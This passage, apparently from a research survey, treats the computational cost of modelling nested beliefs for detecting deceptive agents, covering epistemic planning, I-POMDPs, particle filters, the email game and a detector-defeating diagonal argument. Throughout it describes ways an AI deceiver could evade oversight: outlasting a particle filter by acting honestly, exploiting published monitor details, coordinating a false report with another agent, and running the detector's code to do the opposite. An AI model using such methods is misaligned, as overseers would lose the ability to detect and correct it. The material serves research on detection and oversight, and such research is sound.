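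The search starts with *b* equal to the depth of the goal and raises it whenever it fails to find a plan. It also tracks how many layers are still accurate and abandons a branch when too few remain to evaluate the goal, so any plan it finds is a real solution. For a fixed *b* there are finitely many states to visit, so the version that recognises visited states always stops. If it stops without a plan, the overseer has learned only that a search of this depth finds none, and a deceiver that reasons more deeply may still have one.

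Bolander and colleagues describe planning with reasoning depth bounded by *b* as (*b*+1)-EXPTIME-complete, so each additional layer of reasoning adds an exponential to the tower that bounds the running time. For a fixed *b*, planning is fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents and the number of basic facts. Without a fixed bound on reasoning, planning is tractable if five quantities are all limited: the number of agents, the number of basic facts, the depth of the goal, the depth of the actions' conditions and the length of the plan. If any one of them is unlimited, even verifying a given plan is intractable.

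In tests on several standard planning problems, their program was consistently faster than a search that kept full belief states. Both programs examined similar numbers of states in most cases, so the speedup probably came from making the states smaller. The researchers also designed a task to show the method at its best. An agent has to turn on a row of switches, each watched by a different supervisor, while the other agents believe that nothing has happened. With 8 switches, their program took 16 seconds and the full-state search took 5 minutes. With 9, their program took 3 minutes and the full-state search hadn't finished after 30.

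The new program did so well here because the goal, that all the switches are on, has depth 0, so the program could keep a single world and ignore what anyone believed. It couldn't do this with a depth-1 goal such as "Sally believes the marble is in the basket". The task also shows that a planner can cause false beliefs without representing them. Each supervisor ends up wrong about every switch but their own, and an overseer who inspected the program's search would find no record of those beliefs.

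### What each action costs

Limiting depth costs more when actions depend on beliefs, because errors in the deepest layers move closer to the real world with each action. Bolander and colleagues use a puzzle in which Anne and Bob receive consecutive numbers between 0 and 5. Each sees only their own number. Anne has 3 and Bob has 4. Writing Anne's number first, the relevant worlds form a chain, and the name on each link is the agent who can't tell the two worlds apart:

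(5,4) — Bob — **(3,4)** — Anne — (3,2) — Bob — (1,2) — Anne — (1,0)

Bob now says truthfully, "I don't know your number." This would be false only in (1,0), where Bob has 0 and would therefore know that Anne has 1, so the announcement deletes that world. Anne still can't tell whether Bob has 4 or 2.

Suppose a planner keeps only one layer, the real world and the worlds one link away, which leaves (5,4), (3,4) and (3,2). Before Bob speaks, this smaller model answers every depth-1 question correctly. But (3,2) has lost its link to (1,2), so in the smaller model a Bob with 2 would know that Anne has 3. Bob's announcement therefore wrongly deletes (3,2), and the planner concludes that Anne now knows Bob's number. An overseer using this model would think the announcement had revealed Bob's number to Anne, although she is as unsure of it as before. A planner that keeps two layers retains (1,2)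 and avoids this error.

A model accurate to depth *b* is guaranteed to be accurate only to depth *b* − *d* after an action of depth *d*. Whether the action's precondition holds in a world *k* links from the real one can depend on worlds up to *k* + *d* links from the real one, so the planner can rely on the result only if *k* + *d* ≤ *b*.

This also limits how many layers a plan can need. A plan of *u* actions, each of depth at most *c*, with a goal of depth *o*, needs at most *cu* + *o* layers. In the puzzle, Anne and Bob can learn each other's numbers in two steps. Anne says that she doesn't know Bob's number, which rules out (5,4). Bob can then work out that she has 3, and when he says that he knows her number, Anne can work out his. The two actions and the goal each have depth 1, so three layers are enough. With 20 such actions and the same goal, 21 layers are enough.

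The formula also explains much of the table above. If preconditions and changes depend only on facts, then *c* is 0 and the planner needs only as many layers as the goal, however long the plan is. It then has a finite number of states to tell apart, even if the full belief states keep growing, as they do for the two generals. Anne's trick with the marble needs only one layer because its actions depend only on where people and the marble are. But if *c* is 1, a longer plan may need more layers, and nobody knows in advance how long the plan will be.

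### Counting belief states

Bolander and colleagues also count how many belief states a planner can tell apart. At depth 0, a state consists only of facts, so *p* yes-or-no facts give 2^*p* states. At each greater depth, a state consists of the facts and, for each agent, the set of states from the previous depth that the agent considers possible. If the previous depth has *N* states, each agent has 2^*N* possible sets, so with *a* agents the total is 2^(*p* + *aN*) states.

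For two agents and one fact, such as whether the marble is in the basket, there are 2 states at depth 0. At depth 1 there are 2^(1 + 2×2) = 32. Each agent may think the marble is in the basket, think it isn't, be unsure, or have contradictory beliefs that leave no possibility open, which gives 2 × 4 × 4 combinations. At depth 2 there are 2^(1 + 2×32) = 2^65, or about 3.7 × 10^19. At a billion states per second, a program would need almost 1,200 years to examine them all.

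| Depth | Two agents, one fact | The same, without contradictory beliefs | Two agents, two facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 32 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 2^65 | about 1.4 × 10^11 | 2^2050 |

Leaving out contradictory beliefs makes the numbers much smaller, but they still grow explosively. Adding one fact has an even larger effect, so the method is practical only for few agents and few facts. The numbers are upper limits, and a real search may reach only a small fraction of the states. But to establish that no plan exists, a planner has to check every state its actions can reach.

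To check a single formula in a given history, the detector only has to consider the one belief state that the history leads to, however deep the formula is. The planner, by contrast, may have to visit and distinguish more states as depth increases.

An overseer that is concerned only with short plans can avoid the tower of exponentials. With 10 possible actions and a limit of 20 steps, it could in principle follow each of the roughly 10^20 plans using the full model, with no depth limit, and check whether the goal holds at the end. That is still too many plans for a computer to check, but it is a tiny fraction of the worst-case work for a search that keeps 21 layers.

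## Interactive POMDPs: nested Bayesian models and their approximations

A possible-worlds model can show that Sally considers something possible, but not how likely she thinks it is. Detectors usually need the likelihood, because odd behaviour rarely proves deception, and whether to raise an alarm depends on how probable the deception is and how harmful a mistake would be. The interactive partially observable Markov decision process, or I-POMDP, adds probabilities and payoffs to nested beliefs. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) builds the I-POMDP by extending a standard planning model for a single agent.

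### Planning with one agent

The partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is the standard model of an agent that must act without seeing the whole situation. It consists of sets of states, actions and observations, and three functions. The transition function *T* gives the probability of each next state after an action, the observation function *O* gives the probability of each observation, and the reward function *R* gives the payoff.

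In a common example, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize is behind the other. Opening the prize door gives a reward of 10, opening the tiger's door gives −100, and listening gives −1. A listener hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time.

The agent's belief *b* gives each state a probability. After action *a* and observation *o*, its new belief in state *s*′ is

*b*′(*s*′) = β × *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*) × Σ *b*(*s*) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *s*′)

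The sum over all earlier states *s* predicts where the action leads. *O* then adjusts this prediction for the observation, and β rescales the results so that they add up to 1. An agent that starts at 50% and hears a growl from the left becomes 85% sure that the tiger is on the left. A second growl from the left raises this to 97%. With one move remaining, the agent should open the right-hand door only if it is more than 90% sure, because at exactly 90% the expected payoff of opening it is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, the same as for listening.

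### Adding a second agent

Now suppose Anne and Bob both face the doors, and the tiger moves to a random door whenever either of them opens one. Anne's earlier observations become worthless once Bob opens a door, so she has reason to predict what he will do. She hears a creak if he opens a door and silence if he listens, with 90% accuracy.

In an I-POMDP, an interactive state is a pair (*s*, *m*), where *s* is the physical situation and *m* is a model of Bob. The model is usually a type, which combines his beliefs with his goals and abilities. It can also be a simple rule without beliefs, so Anne can give some probability to Bob acting from habit, like the dog that has only learned to whine.

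Suppose Anne does *a* and observes *o*. Bob does *c* and observes *w*, but Anne sees neither directly. Her new belief is

*b*′(*s*′, *m*′) = β × Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × Pr(*c* | *m*) × *T*(*s*, *a*, *c*, *s*′) × *O*(*o* | *s*′, *a*, *c*) × *Q*(*w* | *s*′, *a*, *c*) × *U*(*m*, *c*, *w*, *m*′)

The sum runs over every *s*, *m*, *c* and *w*, and its factors are:

- *b*(*s*, *m*), the probability that Anne previously gave to this state and this model of Bob
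- Pr(*c* | *m*), the probability that Bob does *c* if *m* describes him, which Anne finds by solving his planning problem
- *T*, the probability that the two actions lead from *s* to *s*′
- *O*, the probability of what Anne observed
- *Q*, the probability that Bob observed *w*
- *U*, which is 1 if doing *c* and observing *w* would turn a Bob described by *m* into one described by *m*′, and 0 otherwise

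For example, suppose that Anne and Bob both start at 50%, that Anne knows this, and that both listen. Anne hears a growl from the left and no creak. The four possible combinations now have these probabilities:

| Tiger | Bob heard | Anne's probability |
|---|---|---|
| left | left | 72.25% |
| left | right | 12.75% |
| right | left | 2.25% |
| right | right | 12.75% |

Anne is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and 74.5% sure that Bob also thinks so.

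Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that neither agent can directly change or observe the other's model. Bob can therefore mislead Anne only through something she observes, as the buyer in the simulated shop did by walking to an apple. An overseer that could read an AI agent's internal states would violate the assumption about observation and might need far less inference.

### Levels, and the work they take

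If Bob also models Anne, computing *U* requires running his update, which requires running hers inside it, and so on. If the nesting is unlimited, a program can only approximate the answer more and more closely. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi therefore end the recursion at level 0, where an agent has beliefs only about the physical state and treats the other agent's actions as noise. A level-1 agent has beliefs about the state and about level-0 models, a level-2 agent about the state and about level-1 models, and so on. These numbers are one higher than in the simulated shop, where the agent with no model of others was at level −1.

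The value of a belief is the best total payoff the agent can expect from it:

*V*(*b*) = max over *a* of [ Σ *b*(*s*, *m*) × Pr(*c* | *m*) × *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*) + γ × Σ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*) × *V*(*b*′) ]

The first sum runs over every *s*, *m* and *c* and gives the expected immediate payoff. The second averages the value of the next belief *b*′ over Anne's possible observations. The factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later payoffs. A program solves the level-0 models first, then uses their predicted actions to solve the level-1 models, and so on up the levels.

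As in the simulated shop, the work grows exponentially with depth. An agent at level *l* with *M* models per level must solve about *M*^*l* POMDPs. A level-3 overseer with 50 models per level considers 50 models of the agent it watches, each of which contains 50 models of the overseer, each of which contains 50 level-0 models of the agent. That makes 50³ = 125,000 POMDPs at level 0 and 2,551 at the levels above. At one second each, solving them all takes about 35 hours. A fourth level would raise this to 74 days.

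The number of level-0 problems depends on uncertainty as well as depth. Suppose the deceiver knows exactly how its overseer works, and the overseer knows this. A level-3 overseer then has 50 × 1 × 50 = 2,500 level-0 problems to solve, while a level-3 deceiver has only 1 × 50 × 1 = 50. Publishing the details of a monitoring system can therefore save the deceiver more work than it saves the overseer.

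The number of models also grows over time, because Bob's beliefs depend on what he has heard. He can hear six combinations of growls, creaks and silence, so 50 models can become 300 after one step and 388,800 after five.

Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi state that solving a finitely nested I-POMDP is PSPACE-hard when the agent plans a limited number of steps ahead, and undecidable when there is no limit. Both results already hold for ordinary POMDPs, so they don't come from nesting. Undecidability matters less here than in epistemic planning, because the agent can settle for an approximate answer. Each round of the standard algorithm multiplies the error by at most the discount factor γ. With payoffs of up to 100 in size and γ = 0.9, 66 rounds bring the answer within 1 point of the optimum, although the work per round can grow enormously.

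### What no fast method can guarantee

*Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, 2011) showed that there is almost certainly no approximation that is always fast for agents that plan a limited number of steps ahead and can use everything they have observed. If a polynomial-time algorithm could always estimate the best achievable payoff to within a fixed percentage, then P would equal PSPACE. This holds even if the algorithm only had to guarantee 1% of the optimum.

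The proof starts from a PSPACE-complete game in which a player and a series of coin flips alternately set the variables of a formula, and the player wants the formula to be true. Lusena and colleagues turn the game into a POMDP in which the player must later repeat the values while the process checks the formula piece by piece. To catch a player who cheats by giving different values the second time, the process keeps a hidden record of one randomly chosen variable. A player whose answer contradicts the record loses all future rewards. Over many rounds, this check removes the incentive to cheat without any model of what the player believes.

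The rounds also create a large gap in payoffs. With 20 variables and 100,000 rounds, a player who loses only one game in 1,024 can expect more than 99,900 points. If no strategy wins more than one game in 1,024, even a player who cheats can expect fewer than 140. An estimate guaranteed to reach 1% of the optimum would be at least 999 in the first case and below 140 in the second, so it would distinguish the two cases.

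This is a worst-case result, and Lusena and colleagues stress that existing algorithms can still be both fast and close to optimal on many POMDPs. They also note that Burago, de Rougemont and Slissenko had shown how to approximate POMDPs in which each observation is compatible with only a small, fixed number of states.

Practical solvers rely on problems having some such structure. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) lists several solvers that scale to problems of useful size, including point-based methods, which plan only for a sample of the beliefs the agent could reach. One of these, SARSOP, computes upper and lower bounds on the best payoff, as *The price of decentralization in managing engineering systems through multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) explains. Users can therefore check how good SARSOP's answer is for their problem.

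These solvers don't carry over easily to I-POMDPs. According to *VOiLA* (2026), almost all scalable solvers start from one given belief, but an I-POMDP needs plans for many modelled agents with different beliefs. The transition function would also have to include the other agent's reasoning, which ordinary POMDP solvers aren't designed to handle.

### The interactive particle filter

For large problems, POMDP solvers typically represent a belief by a set of samples called particles, as *Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) notes. If 85 of 100 particles have the tiger on the left, the agent is 85% sure that it is there. Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz (2014), in *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs*, extended this to nested beliefs. Each of Anne's particles contains a physical state and a model of Bob, and Bob's belief in that model may itself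 be a set of particles. The filter updates them in five steps:

1. For each particle, solve Bob's planning problem approximately and draw an action for him.
2. Draw the next physical state.
3. Make one copy of the particle for each observation Bob might receive, and update his belief in each copy. If he has beliefs about Anne's beliefs, run the whole filter again one level down.
4. Weight each copy by the probability of Bob's observation times the probability of Anne's.
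5. Draw a new set of particles of the original size, choosing copies in proportion to their weights.

In the example above, Anne can start with two particles, one for each position of the tiger, with Bob's belief at 50% in both. Step 3 turns these into four particles, whose rescaled weights are the four probabilities in the table. Step 5 then draws two of the four.

Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz proved that at level 1, with confidence 1 − δ, using *N* particles for one step of planning causes an error of at most √(ln(2/δ) / (2*N*)) times the gap between the best and worst possible payoffs. At 90% confidence, this is about 12% of the gap with 100 particles and 4% with 1,000. Errors accumulate over the steps of a plan. For two steps of the tiger game with 100 particles, the bound was 65 points, but the largest loss in the experiments was 5.6. Above level 1 they found no useful bound, because a slight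 error in Bob's sampled belief can change his predicted action completely.

With 500 particles, the filter took 0.15 seconds for a level-1 update in the tiger game, compared with 22 seconds for a method that used a regular grid of 500 points. At level 2, the filter took 2 minutes 23 seconds and the grid method took almost 35 minutes. The filter's time rose nearly a thousandfold from level 1 to level 2.

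This happens because every particle contains a full set of particles for the level below. With *K* other agents and *N* particles per level, the number of models to solve grows as (*KN*)^*l*. For one other agent, 100 particles and three levels, that is a million models. Looking further ahead also takes more computation. Anne has 3 actions and 6 possible observations, so she can reach 18 beliefs after one step and about 105,000 after four. When the program sampled her observations instead of trying them all, it could plan seven steps ahead in 12 minutes. Without sampling, it ran out of memory after four.

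Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz suggest using fewer particles at deeper levels, arguing that deeply nested beliefs are less likely to affect the best action. This is risky for a detector because a deceiver's plan may depend on those beliefs.

### A deceiver missing from the sample

Suppose an overseer thinks there is a 1% chance that an agent is a deceiver, and represents its belief with 100 particles. Each particle has a 99% chance of containing an honest type, so the probability that none contains a deceiver is 0.99^100, or about 37%. To reduce this to 1%, the overseer needs 459 particles. If it thinks the chance of a deceiver is 0.1%, it needs about 4,600.

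Later evidence can't correct the omission, because the filter updates the modelled agent's beliefs but not its goals, and resampling only copies particles that already exist. Suppose the agent does ten things that are each three times as likely from a deceiver as from an honest agent. Exact updating would raise the probability of deception from 1% to 99.8%, but a filter with no deceiver particle would leave it at zero.

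A deceiver particle can also disappear later. Suppose 1 particle in 100 represents a deceiver who is currently acting just like an honest agent. It has the same weight as the others, and a round of resampling has a 37% chance of dropping it. After enough rounds, all 100 particles are copies of a single original, which has a 99% chance of being honest. A deceiver who acts honestly for long enough can therefore make the overseer's estimated probability of deception fall to zero, although exact updating would have kept it at 1%.

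The overseer can prevent this by reserving, say, 50 particles for deceivers, giving them a combined weight of 1%, and resampling each type separately. This works only for kinds of deceiver the overseer has thought of. For other kinds, it can watch for behaviour that none of its models predicts, as agents did in a simulated ultimatum game by Alon, Barnby and colleagues.

### Merging models that behave alike

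Merging models instead of sampling them also saves work. Zeng and Doshi (2014), in *Exploiting Model Equivalences for Solving Interactive Dynamic Influence Diagrams*, used a graphical form of the I-POMDP and called two models behaviourally equivalent if they prescribe the same actions after the same observations. With one move left in the tiger game, Bob listens whether he is 20% or 80% sure that the tiger is on the left. Fifty models that differ only in this belief therefore reduce to at most three, apart from ties: one in which Bob opens the left door, one in which he listens, and one in which he opens the right door.

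Bob's model affects Anne only through what he does, so she can group the models that lead him to act the same way. Zeng and Doshi proved that she loses nothing by keeping one model from each group and giving it the group's total probability. In the level-2 tiger game, merging models this way cut the time to plan three steps ahead from 3 minutes 24 seconds to 11 seconds. The program still has to solve the initial models to find out which are equivalent, so most of the saving comes from stopping the number of models from growing over time.

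The guarantee covers Anne's choice of action, but a detector may also have to say whether Bob is a deceiver. Suppose Bob misleads her by reflex in one model and on purpose in another. If he always acts the same way in both, merging the models removes the distinction. The guarantee also holds only for the length of the plan. A deceiver who intends to behave honestly for the next ten steps is equivalent to an honest agent in a ten-step plan, so an overseer that expects to watch for longer should keep the two models separate.

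Zeng and Doshi also tried a coarser method that groups all models prescribing the same action at the current step, so there are never more groups than actions. Planning ten steps ahead in the level-2 tiger game took 17 minutes with this method, compared with 2 hours 48 minutes with exact merging. But the groups mix agents with different histories, so the program can predict sequences of actions that none of the original models would produce. These errors could cause a detector to miss a deceiver or raise a false alarm if it judges agents by how their actions fit together over time.

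### Simpler and learned models

Recent work often gives up some of the I-POMDP's generality. *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) points out that this generality often makes optimal plans intractable, and that lighter models can handle many simple situations. One such model it discusses is designed for teams with a common reward, which excludes a deceiver with goals of its own.

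In *A Computable Game-Theoretic Framework for Multi-Agent Theory of Mind*, Zhu, Pan and colleagues (2025) still allow competing goals but only one strategy per level. Level-0 agents act at random or follow a simple rule, and each higher level responds optimally to the levels below. The agent is uncertain only about how deeply the other agent reasons. It starts with an estimate *a*/*b* of the average level and, after watching the other agent play at levels *k*₁ to *k*ₘ in *m* rounds, revises it to (*a* + *k*₁ + … + *k*ₘ)/(*b* + *m*). If *a* is 3 and *b* is 2, the estimate starts at 1.5, and seeing levels 2, 3 and 3 raises it to 2.2. The number of planning problems grows only in proportion to the level, so three levels require a handful instead of 125,000.

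Zhu and colleagues have not yet reported experiments, and their shortcut has a drawback for detectors. In the version where an agent allows for several possible levels at once, it chooses its action as if it will know the other agent's level from the next step on. It therefore sees no benefit in testing the other agent to find out, which a detector may need to do.

*NestRL* (Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues, 2026) replaces explicit belief updates with training. It trains level-1 partners against fixed level-0 policies, then freezes those partners and trains a level-2 agent against them. A neural network summarises what has happened so far, so the agent does not have to solve its partner's planning problem during play. In a cooking game where two players must settle on one of three recipes without talking, the trained agent did better than existing methods, both with unfamiliar adaptive agents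 and with 25 human participants.

The training partners take the place of the models in an I-POMDP. If the designers include no deceivers, the agent has no experience of deception, much like a filter with no deceiver particle. Both players in the cooking game share the same reward, so the game's results don't show whether this kind of training would help an agent recognise a partner that benefits from misleading it.

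## The electronic mail game: when the layers left out change behaviour

Depth-bounded planners and I-POMDPs stop at some layer of belief. Leaving out the deeper layers does little harm if they hardly affect what anyone does. In 1989 the economist Ariel Rubinstein published a game in which those layers determine the outcome. It adds probabilities and payoffs to the story of the two generals who need to attack together.

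The enemy is equally likely to be strong or weak, and only General A finds out which. Strzalecki (2014), in *Depth of Reasoning and Higher Order Beliefs*, gives each general these payoffs:

| Enemy | Both attack | Attack alone | Don't attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Weak | 1 | −2 | 0 |

If the enemy is weak, A's computer emails B's. B's computer automatically confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each email has a small probability ε of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does. Each general then sees how many emails their own computer sent and decides whether to attack.

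A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If it were common knowledge that the enemy was weak, attacking together would be an equilibrium, meaning neither general would gain by backing out alone. After many emails, the generals have many layers of knowledge that the enemy is weak, which seems almost as good as common knowledge.

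### The unanswered email

Suppose ε is 10%, and A's computer has sent one email and received no answer. Either the email went missing, which had a 10% chance, or it arrived and B's confirmation went missing, which had a 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% chance. A therefore assigns a probability of 10/19, or about 53%, to the email having gone missing. In general, this probability is ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε). It is always more than one half, because a confirmation can go missing only if the email before it arrived.

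The generals' decisions follow one from another:

1. If the enemy is strong, A doesn't attack, because attacking costs 2 whatever B does.
2. If B has received nothing, he is 91% sure that the enemy is strong, so he doesn't attack.
3. If A has sent one email and heard nothing, there is a 53% chance that B is in the position of step 2 and won't attack. Even if he would attack otherwise, attacking gives A at best 10/19 × (−2) + 9/19 × 1 = −0.58. She doesn't attack.
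4. If B has confirmed one email and heard nothing more, there is a 53% chance that A is in the position of step 3. The same sum applies to him, so he doesn't attack either.

The same argument applies to each further email, so the generals never attack, even after a thousand confirmations. The exact payoffs matter little, as long as the loss from attacking alone is at least as large as the gain from attacking together.

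Both generals would do better with a simple rule. If A attacked whenever the enemy was weak and B attacked whenever he had received an email, A would average 0.7 and B 0.9 against a weak enemy. But A would do better to break the rule if no confirmation arrived. B would foresee this and want to know that his confirmation had arrived, so the chain of confirmations would start again.

The automatic confirmations are part of the problem. Binmore and Samuelson (2001), in *Coordinated action in the Electronic Mail Game*, studied a version in which messages are voluntary and costly. In one equilibrium, a single message is enough for the players to coordinate, but in another they ignore messages altogether.

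### Same beliefs, opposite behaviour

Weinstein and Yildiz (2007), in *A Structure Theorem for Rationalizability with Application to Robust Predictions of Refinements*, proved that many other games are fragile in the same way. They start with two versions of the email game in which players whose beliefs agree through many layers do opposite things. Their players are deciding whether to attack, but the payoffs also suit two AI agents deciding whether to give their overseer the same false account of a failed job. An agent that tells the truth gets 0, and one that lies gets the following:

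| Situation | Both lie | Lie alone |
|---|---|---|
| A log of the job survives | −0.4 | −1.4 |
| The log is gone | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| The log is gone, and the overseer would believe a lone liar | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The agents initially consider the first two situations equally likely in version 1, and the last two equally likely in version 2. In both versions, the first agent learns which situation is the actual one, and emails go out only in the middle situation. Half of all emails are lost, so an agent whose email goes unanswered thinks there is a 2/3 probability that its own email was lost.

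In version 1, honesty spreads up the chain as caution did among the generals. An agent with an unanswered email expects its partner to tell the truth with probability at least 2/3, so its expected payoff from lying is at most −0.27. In version 2, an agent lies if it knows a lone lie would succeed. An agent that has received nothing thinks its partner probably knows this, so it lies too. The next agent expects its partner to lie with probability at least 2/3, so its expected payoff from lying is at least 0.07, and lying spreads up the chain in the same way.

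Layer 1 is an agent's beliefs about the payoffs, layer 2 is its beliefs about the other agent's layer 1, and so on. An agent that has sent or received a total of 20 emails knows through 20 layers that the middle situation is the real one, whichever version it is in. An overseer that models ten layers exactly therefore has the same model of two honest agents as of two liars, so its verdict will be wrong in one of the versions.

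The structure theorem generalises this example. An action is rationalizable if it survives repeated elimination. The first round removes actions that are never best, whatever the other players do, and each later round removes those that are never best once the others avoid the actions already removed. Suppose several actions are rationalizable for an agent. Then for any one of them, and any number *k*, there is another possible agent whose beliefs almost match the first agent's through layer *k*, and for whom only that action is rationalizable. That remains true after small changes to the second agent's beliefs.

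The theorem assumes that there are finitely many players and actions, that the first agent's beliefs come from a finite model, and that it is common knowledge that everyone reasons without limit. It also requires every action to be the best one under some possible payoffs, whatever the others do. The first and last rows of the table meet this condition, since one makes honesty best and the other makes lying best.

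Penta (2013) argues that this last condition is often stricter than necessary, because it amounts to dropping every assumption of common knowledge about payoffs. Heifetz and Kets (2018) note in *Robust multiplicity with a grain of naiveté* that Penta's work extends the result to games that don't meet it.

Knowing how the agents formed their beliefs also helps. Version 2 assigns probability one half to the overseer believing a lone liar. If the overseer knows that the agents considered this very unlikely from the start, it can rule out version 2. Weinstein and Yildiz point to work by Kajii and Morris, who require these starting probabilities to be similar as well. Under that stricter standard, a nearby model can still make honesty the only outcome in this game, but no nearby model can make lying the only outcome.

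The theorem shows that troublesome beliefs exist, but not that real agents hold them or that a deceiver could plant them. It is most worrying when the overseer has no evidence about the deeper layers and each agent cares a lot about what the other will do.

### Players who expect others to stop thinking

Rubinstein found it hard to believe that generals would not attack after many confirmations. Strzalecki explains why they might attack. In his model, a level-0 general attacks, and each higher level responds optimally to the lower levels it expects to face, as in Zhu and colleagues' framework.

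If everyone expects an opponent exactly one level below their own, no number of emails is enough for every level. A level-10 General A holds back until her computer has sent 6 emails, and a level-100 General A holds back until hers has sent 51.

The result changes if generals expect a mixture of lower levels. Suppose a general's last email went unanswered, and she is sure that the other general will attack if it arrived. With ε at 10%, she should attack too if she thinks there is less than a 63% chance that the other would hold back if it didn't arrive. Strzalecki proved that there is then some number of emails after which every level attacks, provided that generals don't become ever surer, as their level rises, that their opponents are only a few levels below them.

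This still holds if up to a third of the generals reason without limit and know how common such generals are. These unlimited generals attack because they expect most opponents to be limited. A general's beliefs about how deeply others reason can therefore matter more than how deeply it reasons itself. But the result depends on what level-0 generals do, because if they never attack, nobody else does either.

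Heifetz and Kets reply to the structure theorem. They consider an agent that has beliefs about the payoffs and nothing deeper, and thinks the other agent might do anything. If those beliefs leave two actions open, it has no deeper beliefs that could rule one out. An agent that expects to meet such an agent can also have both actions open, and so can an agent that expects to meet that one. Repeating this step, Heifetz and Kets reach agents that reason without limit, and believe through any chosen number of layers that everyone else does too. Both actions remain open to them even if their beliefs change slightly. *Robust multiplicity with (transfinitely) vanishing naiveté* extends this to agents for whom the possibility of limited reasoning appears only in very remote layers of belief.

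This means a detector no longer has to consider whether an unseen layer has settled the agents' choice, but it still has to find out which action they will choose. Heifetz and Kets show that in their models every strict equilibrium, where each player would lose by switching, survives small changes in beliefs. Two agents may therefore both lie or both tell the truth, and the detector needs other evidence, such as their past behaviour, to predict which.

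### How many layers people use

Experiments suggest that people coordinate using a few layers, at least at first. Strzalecki describes one, reported by Camerer, in which people played a version of the email game several times with changing partners and a limit on the number of emails. Few held back in the early rounds, and nobody did after six or more emails. But with practice, people wanted more and more emails before attacking, until the number they wanted exceeded the limit. A shallow model that predicted the early rounds well would have failed in the later ones.

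People didn't learn this when Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet tested a game with 802 participants in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020). Two colleagues arrive at work ten minutes apart, each knowing only their own arrival time. They want to meet in the canteen, but anyone who arrives at 9:00 or later must go to the office, and both get a heavy penalty if they end up in different places. A player who arrives at 8:50 may have a colleague arriving at 9:00, so the office is safer. A player who arrives at 8:40 may have a colleague arriving at 8:50 who reasons this way, and so on back to the earliest bus, so the only safe strategy is always to go to the office.

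Two players who did this with full confidence would have kept $9.80 of their initial $10. The 680 online participants kept $2.36 on average. They chose the canteen around 90% of the time at 8:40 and around half the time at 8:50. When the researchers asked afterwards which arrival time would be safe, about three quarters of participants named a time between 8:30 and 8:50, and fewer than 4% said there was none. A detector that assumed unlimited reasoning would have been wrong about almost everyone who arrived early.

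Kneeland (2016), in *Coordination under limited depth of reasoning*, likewise found that limited-depth models explain the main results of coordinated-attack experiments, while equilibrium theory mispredicts how public and private information affect play. An earlier experiment, reported in *Identifying Higher‐Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015), measured how many layers people use. It found that 93% of participants were rational, 71% also believed that others were, 44% went one layer further, and 22% went at least two further.

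Such figures describe groups better than individuals. *Revisiting the Intra-Team Communication Method to Elicit Level-k Reasoning in Beauty Contests* (2026) found essentially no correlation between how deeply people appeared to reason in two standard games. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2021) warn that the choice of game can distort the measurement. However, Gill and Rosokha (2026), in *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games*, found that cognitive ability and experience predict deeper reasoning.

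A single move may also fit several depths of reasoning. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* discusses a game in which two players claim shares of a pool and get nothing if their claims exceed it. Suppose there are ten coins and a level-0 player claims six. A level-1 player then claims the other four, and a level-2 player, expecting a claim of four, claims six, so an observer can't tell level 2 from level 0. The language models in the study did much worse when they had to infer an opponent's level from 30 past moves than when the researchers described it to them.

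### When a truncated model is safe

A detector can sometimes show that the missing layers don't matter. Weinstein and Yildiz use an earlier result that two agents whose beliefs agree through layer *k* have the same actions left after *k* rounds of elimination. Later rounds can only remove more actions, so if three rounds eliminate lying, an accurate three-layer model is enough to rule it out, whatever the agent believes at higher layers.

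In the email game, this test falls one round short, because an agent that knows the situation through *k* layers needs *k* + 1 rounds to settle on an action. A *k*-layer model therefore leaves both actions possible, though the overseer at least learns that the model can't determine which one the agent will take. The test also assumes that the agent reasons through all the rounds. Only 22% of the participants in Kneeland's 2015 experiment had the beliefs needed for four rounds, so a verdict about people is much safer if it needs only one or two.

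A truncated model can also be safe when the agents themselves reason through only a limited number of layers. According to Heifetz and Kets, if an agent thinks it very unlikely that the other reasons beyond layer *k* − 1, its own beliefs beyond layer *k* hardly affect the prediction. This assumption is reasonable for strangers playing a new game, but riskier for experienced players and for two copies of one AI system that know they are copies, since neither has reason to expect a partner who reasons less deeply. The model must also stay accurate through layer *k* as events unfold, which is harder when actions depend on beliefs.

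An overseer that can't learn what the agents expect of each other may be able to change their payoffs instead. If both agents know that a log will always survive, each does worse by lying, whatever the other does, so the overseer needs only the first layer to predict that rational agents will tell the truth.

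## Two agents that must predict each other

The deceivers in the previous sections had to work out what the detector would conclude. If an AI agent has a copy of its detector's program, it can instead run the program and read the verdict before it acts.

### Doing the opposite

Suppose an overseer has a program *D* that predicts whether an agent's next report will be honest. *D* reads the agent's code and a description of the situation, and outputs "honest" or "lie". The agent follows two steps:

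1. Run *D* on this code and this situation.
2. If the output is "honest", lie. If it is "lie", be honest.

Whatever *D* outputs is wrong. Simulating the agent doesn't help, because the simulated agent starts by running *D*, which simulates the agent again, and the computation never ends. This is a diagonal argument, the kind Alan Turing used to prove that no program can decide which programs halt.

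The argument works only if the agent has *D* and the same inputs, the agent finishes running *D* before it has to act, and *D* gives a definite verdict that doesn't depend on chance.

It is also less damaging to an overseer than it looks. A deceiver wants to lie when *D* outputs "honest", but it gains nothing by being honest just to prove *D* wrong. If it lies whatever *D* outputs, *D* can output "lie" and be right. If it does turn honest whenever *D* outputs "lie", an overseer whose program always outputs "lie" gets a false alarm every time but never receives a false report.

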